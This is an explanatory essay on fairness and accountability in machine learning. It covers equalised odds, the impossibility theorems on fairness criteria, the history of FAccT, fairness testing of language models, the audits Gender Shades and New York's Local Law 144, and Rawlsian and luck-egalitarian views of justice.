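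They objected to demographic parity for two reasons. First, as Dwork and colleagues had pointed out, equal acceptance rates can hide bad choices within a group, which can happen without malice if a lender has little data on that group. Second, when base rates differ, as they do in the loan example, demographic parity forbids perfect decisions, which equalised odds always allows.

A bank can meet equalised odds without retraining its model, because Hardt and colleagues adjust the decisions afterwards. In the loan example, the bank approves 90% of creditworthy native-born applicants and 75% of creditworthy immigrants. It also approves 40% of the native-born applicants who would default and 12.5% of such immigrants. To equalise both pairs of rates, the bank can do two things:

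- refuse, at random, one in 11 of the native-born applicants it would have approved
- approve, at random, three in 11 of the immigrants it would have refused.

In both groups, about 82% of those who would repay and 36% of those who would default now get a loan. If the bank has only its model's yes-or-no decisions, it cannot do better under equalised odds except by lending to everybody or nobody.

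About 65 creditworthy native-born applicants are now refused loans by lottery. Total defaults rise from 130 to about 218, and the share of approved immigrants who repay falls from 90% to 77%. A bank that also has the underlying scores can usually lose less by using a different cut-off for each group. Either way, the bank must treat applicants differently because of where they were born, which anti-discrimination law may forbid.

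Hardt and colleagues see the cost to the bank as an advantage. When a model predicts badly for immigrants, creditworthy immigrants usually suffer for its mistakes. Under equalised odds the bank loses money instead, and it can reduce its losses by collecting better data. This is a good argument where better data exist, but they may not exist for somebody who has just arrived in the country.

The paper also proves a limit on every criterion listed above. They use only the outcomes, the decisions or scores, and the groups. Two situations can produce identical figures for these through different causes, and people might consider only one of the situations unfair. No test that uses these figures alone can tell the two apart.

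### Why the criteria conflict

Suppose a model predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people. The base rate of reoffending is 50% in group A and 20% in group B. In both groups, the model flags 80% of the people who will reoffend, and 80% of the people it flags will reoffend. These figures determine all the model's other error rates in each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 500 | 200 |
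| True cases the model flags (80%) | 400 | 160 |
| All people the model flags | 500 | 200 |
| False alarms | 100 | 40 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

People who will not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. Nobody designed the model to do this, and it is equally good at finding people who will reoffend in both groups. Group A has more people who will reoffend, so the model flags more people there, and its false alarms come from a smaller number of people who will not.

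Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general rule:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

FPR is the false positive rate and p is the base rate. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who are true cases, and TPR is the share of true cases that the model flags. In the example, the second factor is 0.25 and the third is 0.8 for both groups. The first factor is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B, so their false positive rates are 20% and 5%.

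The designers could equalise the false positive rates, but the model would get worse by another measure. If they raised group B's rate to 20%, the model would flag 160 people who will not reoffend along with the 160 who will, so only half of its flags in that group would be correct. If they lowered group A's rate to 5% and kept 80% of its flags correct, the model would find only 100 of the 500 people in that group who will reoffend.

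Some critics thought that ProPublica should have counted only COMPAS scores above 7 as high risk, but Chouldechova found a significant imbalance in the error rates at that cut-off too. Chouldechova also calculated how such an imbalance could affect sentences. With the false positive rates in ProPublica's table, if a court gave 12 months to everyone with a higher score and two months to everyone else, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve about two months more, on average, than white defendants who would not have reoffended.

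Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. They imposed three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in either group with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% are true cases.
- Balance for the positive class: true cases have the same average score in both groups.
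- Balance for the negative class: everybody else also has the same average score in both groups.

A little algebra shows why the three conflict. Let h be the average score of the true cases and l the average score of everyone else. If the scores are calibrated, the average score in a group equals its base rate p. The average is also made up of the true cases' scores and everyone else's, so

p = p × h + (1 − p) × l

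which rearranges to

l/(1 − h) = p/(1 − p).

The two balance conditions make the left side the same for both groups. But the right side is 1 for a base rate of 50% and 0.25 for a base rate of 20%, so the equation cannot hold for both. The only exception is when l is 0 and h is 1, which makes the division undefined. Every true case then scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

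All three conditions can therefore hold together only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. If base rates are equal, giving everyone the same score always meets all three, but that score cannot distinguish between people. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that meeting the conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to scores assigned by judges or loan officers as well as by software.

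### Is fairness impossible?

These theorems rule out only certain combinations of criteria, and only when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. A designer can still satisfy any one of the criteria, and sometimes two. For example, with base rates of 50% and 20%, flags can be equally reliable and false positive rates can be equal if the model flags a smaller share of the true cases in group A.

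Which criterion to give up depends on what happens to the people flagged. If a high score leads to jail, a false positive can put an innocent person there for months. Some courts instead use risk scores to offer help, such as support for people on supervised release. In that case, people wrongly flagged get help they did not need, and the harm falls on those wrongly scored as low risk, who miss out on it. Chouldechova argues more generally that fairness is a social and ethical concept that statistics alone cannot settle. An instrument that meets a fairness criterion may still do unequal harm, depending on how and where people use it.

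The size of the conflict also depends on how far apart the base rates are. If the base rates in the worked example were 50% and 45%, the false positive rates would be 20% and about 16%. Many people could accept that difference, but false positive rates of 20% and 5% are much harder to ignore.

One can also question the base rates. Better records might show that two groups differ less than arrest figures suggest, and better schools or policing might reduce a real difference. This is a sound reason to work on the causes, but it does not help a judge who must decide now whether to release someone.

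Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, used the Broward County data to study the trade-off between fairness criteria and public safety, and found that it could be large in practice. A county that equalises error rates may have to detain more people who would not have committed crimes or release more people who go on to commit them, and the victims of those crimes also have a claim to fair treatment.

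Test researchers had largely stopped when they reached a similar point in 1976, but machine-learning researchers carried on. They had a growing number of systems to study and a public that had heard of COMPAS, and they were building their own institutions.

### From workshop to conference

The workshop returned in the following years, and other researchers started similar ones on recommendation systems and language technology. The first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAT*) took place at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018, with Barocas as general chair. A press release in the FAccT archive announced more than 450 attendees, 17 refereed papers and six tutorials.

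The two papers that won prizes show that the organisers wanted both theoretical and applied work. In one, Aditya Menon and Robert Williamson analysed the trade-off between fairness and accuracy mathematically. In the other, Chouldechova and colleagues studied a risk model that child-protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used to screen calls to a hotline. The programme also included *Gender Shades*, an audit of commercial face-analysis software. Foundations and technology companies paid for the meeting.

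In 2019 the conference became affiliated with the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main professional society for computer scientists. For the 2020 meeting in Barcelona, the organisers added separate tracks for law and for the social sciences and humanities. Shin (2020), in *Critiquing and rethinking at ACM FAT 2020*, describes the meeting as someone who had attended every year. There were new sessions for criticism of the field itself, including one on when engineers should refuse to build a system. In one tutorial, participants compared a computer science paper on racial bias in online comments with a social science paper on how members of a minority use certain words. Shin thought the computer scientists clearly lacked knowledge of the subject.

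Hongsup Shin also complained that each talk lasted only eight minutes, too short for people from one discipline to follow equations from another. He wanted the organisers to invite more people from the companies that researchers kept criticising. He noted a paper by Reuben Binns, which argued that the supposed conflict between individual and group fairness rests on a misconception, and that researchers should look at where the unfairness comes from. Right after the Barcelona meeting, the conference took its present name, FAccT.

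In June 2026 FAccT met in Montreal, where the workshop had begun. FAccT (2026) reports 985 submissions, up from 812 the year before, and 325 accepted papers (33%). The programme chairs attribute the larger programme partly to a new revise-and-resubmit procedure. They gave 304 authors or teams three and a half weeks to revise their papers, and accepted 216 of the revised papers. Reviewers were harder to find, and the 640 who took part had heavier workloads than the chairs wanted.

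The subject matter has also broadened. Evaluation was the main area of 115 of the accepted papers, compared with 32 for developing and deploying systems, 30 for law and policy, and 30 for the moral foundations of the field. New formulas for fair classifiers, the typical contribution of 2016, would now be a small part of the programme.

### Language models

The 2016 criteria apply when a system makes a decision about a person and someone can later compare that decision with what happened. This is sometimes true of large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge amounts of text and can write many kinds of text themselves. For example, a bank might ask an LLM whether an applicant is likely to repay a loan. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) shows how to apply the criteria in such cases. The user puts each applicant's details into a prompt, reads the probability that the model assigns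 to each answer, and then adjusts the decisions. As with Hardt and colleagues' method, the user does not have to retrain the model, which is useful because the companies behind many LLMs do not let outsiders alter them.

Most requests to a chatbot don't require it to approve or refuse anyone, so there is no false positive rate to measure. For example, an immigrant and a native-born applicant might each ask for help with a letter to the bank. The chatbot's letters may differ in tone, length and advice, but no later event will show which was "correct".

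Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, went through the established definitions one by one and found that none of them carries over to a general-purpose model. Four of their reasons are especially important:

- Hiding protected attributes is hopeless, because they run all through ordinary writing. Remove "Portugal" from a sentence saying that Alice grew up there and so had an easy time in South America, and the sentence stops making sense.
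- Group fairness needs a defined population. A county can check a risk score on its own defendants, but an LLM serves people everywhere, for countless purposes, and a model that is fair for one population may be unfair for another.
- Individual fairness would need a separate measure of similarity for every task an LLM performs, and it is hard enough to justify one for a single task.
- The same information can be improper in one use and essential in another. A lender should ignore an applicant's sex, but a doctor may need to know it.

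Unlike Kleinberg and colleagues, Anthis and colleagues did not derive their impossibility claim mathematically, as they acknowledge, and they allow that someone might invent a definition of fairness that avoids the problems. Their argument is strongest against promises of a model that is fair in general, and much weaker against testing a model for one use in one place, which they themselves recommend.

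Some researchers have tried to adapt the criteria anyway. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (2025) applies demographic parity to reward models, which rate an LLM's answers during training. This means the average rating must be roughly equal across social groups. But different groups may ask about different things. If students ask harder questions than pensioners, the answers they receive may get lower ratings even though the model treats everybody alike.

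*Equitable Intelligence in Practice* (2026), an audit of LLMs for library enquiries, instead trains classifiers to guess a user's demographic group from the LLM's reply, with giveaways such as "Mr." and "Ms." removed. If the classifiers do significantly better than chance, the replies must contain some trace of the group. The audit makes nine comparisons for each setting and characteristic, so it divides the usual significance level of 0.05 by nine to limit false alarms. It treats a positive result as a reason to look more closely, which is sensible because a librarian who gives two people different answers may be serving both well.

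A model that treats all groups alike can even get the law wrong. US law lets a synagogue prefer Jewish candidates for some posts, and a shop that bans headwear may have to make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. Yet when Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness tests for language models in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, they found that 32 assumed a fair model would treat all groups alike.

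One team wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half of which required models to distinguish between groups and half to treat them equally. Two models that scored at least 0.95 out of 1 on established fairness tests seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. In nearly every case, adding instructions to be unbiased made the models worse at recognising real differences. One model correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation, but changed its answer when told to be fair.

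Those models were from 2024. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6-Luna, on four of the same question sets. They suspected that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment as a shortcut when they must judge the situation and answer in one step. So they had each model first decide whether the situation called for equal or different treatment, then answer the question. This method did best at recognising differences in 28 of 40 combinations of model and question set. But the shortcut is probably only part of the explanation, because giving models the correct first decision did not always improve their final answers.

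Both papers also depend on someone's judgment about which answers are right. One set of questions asks whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black Americans into occupations where they are underrepresented, and counts "yes" as correct. Many Americans would disagree. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise users to choose the sets that match their own values. A high score on those questions therefore shows agreement with a moral position rather than knowledge of the law, which is what the legal questions test.

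Even when people agree on the values, the result of a fairness audit can depend on how the model is prompted. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on texts about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They tried 3,200 combinations of wording, random settings and type of text. When the model continued a story, it used stereotyped words more than 5% of the time for all four groups. When it wrote a human-resources memo, it stayed below 5% for all four. With 5% as the threshold, the model would fail an audit that used only stories but pass one that used only memos. That threshold is a convention, and one small model cannot show how common such reversals are, but the result casts doubt on any audit that uses a single type of prompt.

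Many evaluators also drop refusals as missing data, which can hide unequal treatment. If a chatbot writes equally good letters for Christians and Muslims but refuses 2% of requests from one group and 10% from the other, these evaluators would find no difference. Vladimirova and colleagues want researchers to publish a "Fairness Card" with every result, stating the prompts and settings they used, how they scored the answers and how they handled refusals.

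## How did accountability become a research agenda of its own?

Philosophers of computing were already asking in the 1990s who should answer for harm caused by software. Scholars of public administration, journalists and lawyers worked on accountability separately. Most of them cared more about who could demand an explanation, and what would happen if it was inadequate, than about formulas for error rates.

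### Four reasons why nobody steps forward

In 1996, the year "Bias in Computer Systems" appeared, its co-author Helen Nissenbaum also published "Accountability in a Computerized Society". She built on the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, under which people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault. Accountable people step forward to answer for such harms. Nissenbaum feared that as organisations handed more tasks to computers, nobody would step forward, and she described four barriers:

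- Many hands. So many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell who caused the harm.
- Bugs. Programmers treat errors as a natural hazard of software, so no one seems to be at fault.
- The computer as scapegoat. People blame the machine and stop looking for a person. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting.
- Ownership without liability. Software companies keep the rights of an owner but disclaim responsibility for damage, often in terms that customers accept by opening a package or clicking a button.

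The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave at least six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. After these accidents, the US Food and Drug Administration changed its reporting requirements for radiation equipment. Ethics Unwrapped's teaching case *Therac-25* applies the four barriers to the accidents.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, argues that machine learning has raised some of the barriers to accountability. A company that adapts another firm's pre-trained model also takes on the choices of strangers who did not know what it would use the model for. Errors have also become easier to excuse. Suppose a developer promises that a program for detecting skin cancer will be right 94% of the time. Among 1,000 patients it will be wrong about 60 times, and the developer can call every one of those errors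 expected, including any that came from carelessness. In 1996 "it's a bug" could be a plain dodge, but some error in a statistical model is unavoidable. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing a harm back through a chain of models and suppliers as a technical problem that people can work on.

### An actor and a forum

Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration, began studying accountability because he was worried about the European Union, whose new agencies seemed to answer to nobody in particular. He complained that accountability had become "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and wanted a definition narrow enough for a researcher to check whether an accountability arrangement existed. His model, in which an actor answers to a forum, can therefore be used as a list of tests.

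Some scholars would have dropped the last test, that the actor may face consequences. Bovens kept it because an actor who faces no possible consequences is only supplying information, but he interpreted "consequences" broadly. He included bad publicity and penalties that someone else imposes. For example, an ombudsman usually cannot enforce a finding, but a parliament that reads it can put pressure on a minister.

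Bovens distinguished five types of forum, which for a bank's lending model might be a parliamentary committee (political), a court (legal), a financial regulator (administrative), a professional body for engineers (professional) and a borrowers' association (social). These forums apply different standards, so a bank could satisfy one and fail another. He also set out four ways around the problem of many hands. A forum can hold responsible the whole organisation, the person at the top, any member of the group, or each individual in proportion to what they did. The last is the fairest, but outsiders can seldom work out who did what, so courts often hold the organisation responsible instead.

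Even when the actor is clear, the forum may not be. Cooper and colleagues describe a model that makes more errors about one group. If the bank's model makes more errors about immigrants and wrongly refuses one immigrant woman, the bank might owe an explanation to her alone or to every immigrant who faced the higher risk.

Bovens wrote about officials, but Maranke Wieringa used his model in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms* (2020) to organise what others had written about algorithms. The review appeared at the Barcelona conference and covered 242 articles from 2008 to 2018, concentrating on 93 of them. The search had to go well beyond the phrase "algorithmic accountability" because researchers in different disciplines used different words. The AI Index has no accountability category in its paper counts.

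The articles covered the actor and the content of a good account at length. Wieringa distinguished between the people who decide what a system is for, those who build it and those who use it, since each group has different things to explain. Before a system is built, someone should be able to justify having it at all and say which alternatives they rejected. During development, somebody chooses the training data and decides how much error is acceptable. Later, somebody should check whether the original reasons still hold, because old software can keep applying a policy that has since changed. Publishing the code answers few of these questions. Wieringa described transparency as an invitation to look for yourself, and accountability as "let me tell you how it works, and why".

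The literature covered enforcement in much less detail. Many authors called for new oversight bodies, but few described how one would work. Wieringa also found that they seldom cited accountability theory, so they were partly redeveloping ideas that scholars of government already had.

### Investigating from outside

Journalists had meanwhile begun to act as a forum without permission. In *Algorithmic Accountability Reporting*, Diakopoulos (2013) doubted that disclosure would help them much. Companies guard their trade secrets, US freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold their suppliers' trade secrets, and people can game a ranking once they know its formula. Reporters can instead vary a system's inputs, record its outputs and infer the rule it follows.

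The *Wall Street Journal* did this with online prices. Its reporters simulated visits to shopping sites from different places and found that prices at the office-supplies chain Staples depended mostly on the customer's distance from a rival's store, which explained about 90% of the pattern. ProPublica had a harder task with emails from Barack Obama's 2012 campaign, because it could see the messages but not the data behind them. In one case it reported that the campaign was choosing messages by age, when the campaign was actually using donation history, which is correlated with age. Diakopoulos concluded that reporters still have to interview people and read documents, because a correlation cannot establish what a designer intended. ProPublica's COMPAS investigation three years later was this type of work.

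Social scientists had long used audits to detect discrimination. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sent out pairs of testers to see whether landlords treated Black and white applicants differently, and researchers later tested employers in a similar way with invented résumés. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) proposed adapting these audits to internet platforms.

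American Airlines owned SABRE, a reservation system that listed its competitors' flights as well as its own. Its staff noticed that travel agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they adjusted the ranking to favour the airline's own flights, a practice they called "screen science". When Congress asked about this, the airline's president, Robert Crandall, said it had built the system to favour its own flights. In 1984 regulators ordered the owners of such systems to disclose their ranking criteria to anyone who asked.

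Disclosure of this kind is one of the paper's five designs.

| Design | What the researchers do | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Read the program | Its behaviour also depends on the data; disclosure can help spammers |
| Noninvasive user audit | Ask users what they see, or collect it with their consent | Poor memories, unrepresentative samples, no way to isolate causes |
| Scraping audit | Send a platform many automated requests | May break its terms of service; no random assignment |
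| Sock puppet audit | Create artificial users who differ in one characteristic | Feeds false data to the platform; legal risk |
| Crowdsourced audit | Recruit many people to act as testers | Cost |

Christian Sandvig and colleagues preferred crowdsourcing, mainly for legal reasons. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act seemed to make it a crime to use a program to imitate a person, but not to pay a person to do the same thing. A lawyer had told one of them that scraping was almost certainly illegal. Sandvig and other researchers later sued the government, and the risk shrank in 2020 when a federal judge concluded that breaking a website's terms of service for this kind of research was not a crime under the Act.

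Audits also waste the time of people who have done nothing wrong, without their consent, so researchers need an important question to justify them. A business professor at Columbia University once sent New York restaurants false complaints of food poisoning to study customer service, and the owners of two dozen restaurants sued.

The audit designs have lasted, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has recommended nearly the same list to regulators, adding audits through a platform's own programming interface. But all except the code audit need a system that outsiders can access. Researchers have audited social media and online shops far more often than hiring, policing, insurance or banking, where discrimination matters at least as much and the software is internal to an organisation. They have also concentrated on a few large platforms, on the United States and on English.

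### Proofs and records from inside

For systems that outsiders cannot reach, the organisation itself has to supply the evidence. In *Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article, Joshua Kroll and colleagues showed how it could do so without giving away its rule. The idea developed the encrypted records that Kroll and Ed Felten had presented in Montreal. For a bank it would work roughly like this:

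1. Before it takes applications, the bank publishes a cryptographic commitment, a string of characters computed from its scoring rule. Nobody can work out the rule from the string, but the bank cannot later swap in a different rule that matches it.
2. With each decision, the bank supplies a zero-knowledge proof. This is mathematical evidence that the committed rule, applied to that applicant's data, gives that decision, and it reveals nothing else about the rule.
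3. The applicant or a regulator checks the proof. If there is a lawsuit, a court can order the bank to hand over the rule and compare it with the commitment.

If the rule involves chance, as in a lottery for school places, the organisation must also commit in advance to its source of random numbers. Otherwise it could repeat the draw until it got the result it wanted.

Kroll and colleagues use the term "procedural regularity" to mean that an organisation announced its rules beforehand and applied them in every case. This protects against favouritism but not against a bad rule, since a bank that refused everyone with a foreign surname could pass every check for it. Cooper and colleagues have a related objection to the phrase "accountable algorithms", which is that only people and organisations can owe anyone an explanation.

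Other proposals relied on documentation. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues suggested that developers publish a model card with every trained model. This short document would list the model's intended uses, the data used to test it and its performance for different groups, including combinations such as older women. A bank that bought a model could then see whether the supplier had tested it on people like the bank's applicants. However, the card is addressed to the public at large and gives no one the power to question what it says or leaves out.

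In 2020, Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a procedure for internal audits, borrowing from industries such as aerospace, where engineers document risks before a product goes into service. A company's auditors would set the scope, map the people involved, collect documents, test the system and then decide with the developers whether to release it. These auditors work for the company they are judging, but they can see training data and design decisions that no outsider could, and can stop a harmful product before anyone uses it.

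In an impact assessment, an organisation gives its account even earlier, by describing whom a planned system might harm and how it will prevent this, ideally with comments from those people. Canada has required its federal departments to carry out these assessments for automated decisions since 2019, with stricter duties for systems that could do more harm. Wieringa's review notes that such assessments are limited because nobody can foresee everything that will happen once a system is in use.

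### Gender Shades

The best-known audit, *Gender Shades*, tested products that guess a person's sex from a photograph. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru presented it at the first FAT* conference in 2018. They suspected that tests on the usual photo collections missed a problem, because around 80% or more of the faces in two of those collections were light-skinned. They built a new collection from official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and labelled each by sex and by skin type, using a scale from dermatology.

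They then ran the photographs through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Microsoft's product misclassified 6.3% of the faces, Face++'s 10% and IBM's 12.1%. Error rates differed widely by skin tone and gender. IBM's product misclassified about 94 of the roughly 270 darker-skinned women and almost none of the lighter-skinned men.

Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies their results before publication, and the press covered the audit widely. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test on the same photographs to see whether the companies had improved. They added two competitors not named in the first audit, Amazon and Kairos.

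| Company | Error for lighter-skinned men, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error for darker-skinned women, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit, and all three did much better on darker-skinned women. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't named, did about as well in the follow-up as the named companies had at first, though Amazon disputed the follow-up. The comparison is unusually good evidence that an audit changed something, because the unnamed companies give some idea of what would have happened without it. But the companies weren't chosen at random, and the two groups may have differed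 in other ways. The named companies also knew which test they had failed, so they may have improved more on photographs like these than on faces in general.

No law obliged any of these companies to respond. The forum was two researchers and the newspapers, and the consequence was embarrassment, which Bovens would count as a consequence. Only the companies that the researchers had named faced it.

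### New York writes audits into law

New York City tried to make such testing routine with Local Law 144, which it enacted in 2021 and began to enforce on 5 July 2023. The law covers automated tools that employers use to choose people for jobs or promotions. An employer may not use one unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

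The main measure in an audit is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool passes 60 of 200 men (30%) and 30 of 150 women (20%), the ratio for women is 0.67. US federal guidelines have long treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city set no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.67 complies with Local Law 144 and may keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The ratio is a version of demographic parity and, like other versions, doesn't measure whether the right people were selected. Audits must cover sex and race but need not cover age or disability.

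The auditor decides much of the rest. The city's rules call for historical data from the tool's use, but *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they do not settle how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino work for an auditing company that sells software for complying with the law, so they have a commercial interest in the subject as well as direct experience of it. Their paper *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) lists unreliable data and the coverage of demographic groups among the problems they met. Many applicants, for example, do not state their race, and an auditor cannot calculate a selection rate for people whose group is unknown.

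To check compliance with the law, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers had not necessarily broken the law, because it applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An applicant who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer uses no such tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law.

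Lara Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 people who worked with the law and reached a similar conclusion. The city had not clearly defined which tools were covered or who counted as independent, so auditors, vendors and employers worked it out among themselves. By 2025 employers had published enough audits for Marissa Gerchick and colleagues to study them in a FAccT paper. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city department responsible for enforcement had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

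### When is an audit accountability?

Local Law 144 does poorly on Bovens's tests. Employers must publish audit results, but no one in particular has to read them, applicants have no right to question them, and penalties depend on a department that seldom checks. Critics of the auditing movement think this is typical. In *Transparent to whom*, Kemper and Kolkman argue that holding an algorithm to account requires a critical audience, people who understand the material well enough to challenge it. Wieringa warns of "virtue-washing", in which a company volunteers for mild scrutiny to avoid the compulsory kind. An audit that no company can fail may be worse than no audit, because it lets companies advertise that they have passed.

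Defenders of outside audits can point to *Gender Shades*, which got the kind of results a regulator might want without inside access or the power to punish. They can also argue that an audit need not impose sanctions itself, since housing audits became evidence in discrimination lawsuits, where courts imposed them. Both replies are sound within limits, but *Gender Shades* had two advantages that audits of a lender's scoring model or an employer's screening tool lack. Anyone could buy access to the face analysis systems and submit photographs, and the companies sold to customers who followed the news.

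Outside auditors can speak freely but often have little access to what they are auditing, while internal auditors have much more access but depend on the company. A public body with legal powers can in principle have both access and independence, as the Commission for Racial Equality did when it investigated St George's.

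## How did justice enter the field, and what does it ask that fairness does not?

At the first FAT* conference in 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru described how companies had improved their products in response to *Gender Shades*. Sebastian Benthall, then a doctoral student, recalls in *Critical reflections on FAT\* 2018* that some people in the audience saw a victory, while others found it hard to celebrate a better tool for automated surveillance. He thought the conference was full of well-meaning people looking for technical fixes to social and economic problems, and he wanted it to add a "J" to its name, for justice.

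Philosophers brought in theories about what people owe each other, which could help researchers choose between fairness criteria. Activists and social scientists doubted that any fairness criterion was the right place to start.

### What kind of equality?

At the same conference, Reuben Binns presented *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017), a survey of the philosophical literature that begins with the question of what makes discrimination wrong. Some philosophers think the wrong lies in the decision-maker's hostility or contempt. Software has neither, so on this view the bank's model cannot discriminate, but its builders can if they intended the bias or carelessly ignored it.

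Others say that discrimination fails to treat people as individuals, as when an employer rejects a smoker because smokers are less productive on average. But an employer who uses a test also generalises, from test scores to performance at work. If that reply is right, the smoker's real complaint is that the employer used a crude generalisation when a better one was available. Binns concluded that "fairness" in machine learning is best understood as a placeholder for several ideas about equality.

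Philosophers disagree about what should be equal. Candidates include welfare, income and other resources, people's ability to do the things they value, and their standing as citizens. The answer may vary with the setting. Most people accept tests for jobs but not for voting, because the right to vote shouldn't depend on talent. Binns suggests that equal opportunity may therefore suit a hiring model, while airport security may need to search every group at the same rate, even if base rates differ, so that no group feels singled out.

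### Two verdicts on the same scores

Luck egalitarianism holds that inequalities are acceptable if they result from people's choices and unjust if they result from bad luck. Two immigrants, for example, might have the same credit score, just below a bank's cut-off. One repaid every loan for 15 years in another country, but the local credit bureau has no record of it. The other has a long local record and missed several payments on a sports car. The bank considers them equally risky and refuses both. A luck egalitarian would want to correct the first refusal and might let the second stand.

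The theory also gives reasons to object to some data that would pass fairness tests. Much of the argument over COMPAS was about race, but the tool also used facts such as crime in a person's family or neighbourhood. Binns points out that a luck egalitarian would object to these facts whether or not they correlate with race, because people don't choose their relatives.

But choice is a difficult standard to apply. Suppose a third applicant has a low score because she left her job to care for her father. She chose to do so, but the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects that a theory is wrong if it makes carers bear the whole cost of caring. The bank would also have to find out why each applicant is short of money, but its records seldom show this and many applicants would rather not explain.

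John Rawls instead asked, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own position in it. He thought they would choose equal basic liberties first, then fair equality of opportunity, under which people of similar ability have similar prospects whatever their class, race or sex. The difference principle comes last, and it allows inequalities in income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect only if they benefit the worst-off as much as possible.

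Rawls meant these principles for a society's main institutions. In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Iason Gabriel, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, argues that they now cover AI systems that help to run those institutions, including systems for credit, welfare and parole, because such systems deeply affect people's chances in life and influence how millions of separate transactions add up to inequality across a society. The difference principle then requires a system to do as much for the worst-off as any alternative design could, not just to improve on the status quo.

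In the loan example, suppose a loan leaves a borrower £1,000 better off if she repays it and £2,000 worse off if she defaults. The bank can keep its model, equalise the odds by lottery as Hardt and colleagues proposed, or buy foreign credit records that identify half of the 150 immigrants it wrongly refuses.

| Lending rule | Average gain per native-born applicant | Average gain per immigrant applicant |
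|---|---|---|
| Present model | £560 | £350 |
| Equalised odds by lottery | £509 | £200 |
| Present model with foreign records | £560 | £425 |

The lottery is the only rule of the three that satisfies equalised odds, and it leaves both groups worse off than the present model. Among immigrants who get a loan through the lottery after the model refused them, three in ten repay and the rest default. Immigrants would gain from the lottery, on average, only if a default cost the borrower less than about £430. If immigrants are the worst-off group, the difference principle favours using the foreign records.

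That "if" matters, because the worst-off people in a society may never apply for a bank loan, and no bank can see the whole distribution of wealth. The difference principle also comes last in Rawls's order of priority. *Measuring justice in machine learning* (2020) criticises attempts to build his theory into technology because they ignore this order, and doubts that anyone should apply the entire theory to something like a text-messaging app. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) notes that a statistically fair system can still be unjust if it infringes basic liberties. A bank that read every customer's private messages to improve its scores might be an example. Gabriel thinks privacy may now belong on Rawls's list of liberties.

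Gabriel also draws on Rawls's condition of publicity, which requires that citizens be able to know and accept the grounds on which their main institutions work. Under this condition, a lender would have to test its model before use and explain the results in plain language, and higher profits alone would not be enough to justify the model.

### Where the metrics and the theories meet

In *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021), Matthias Kuppler and three colleagues found only weak links between the standard fairness metrics and theories of distributive justice. Demographic parity matches luck egalitarianism fairly well, if one assumes that differences between groups are a matter of luck. Metrics based on equality of opportunity suit only decisions that should give people what they deserve, not those that should make people more equal, bring everyone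 up to a sufficient level or put the worst-off first.

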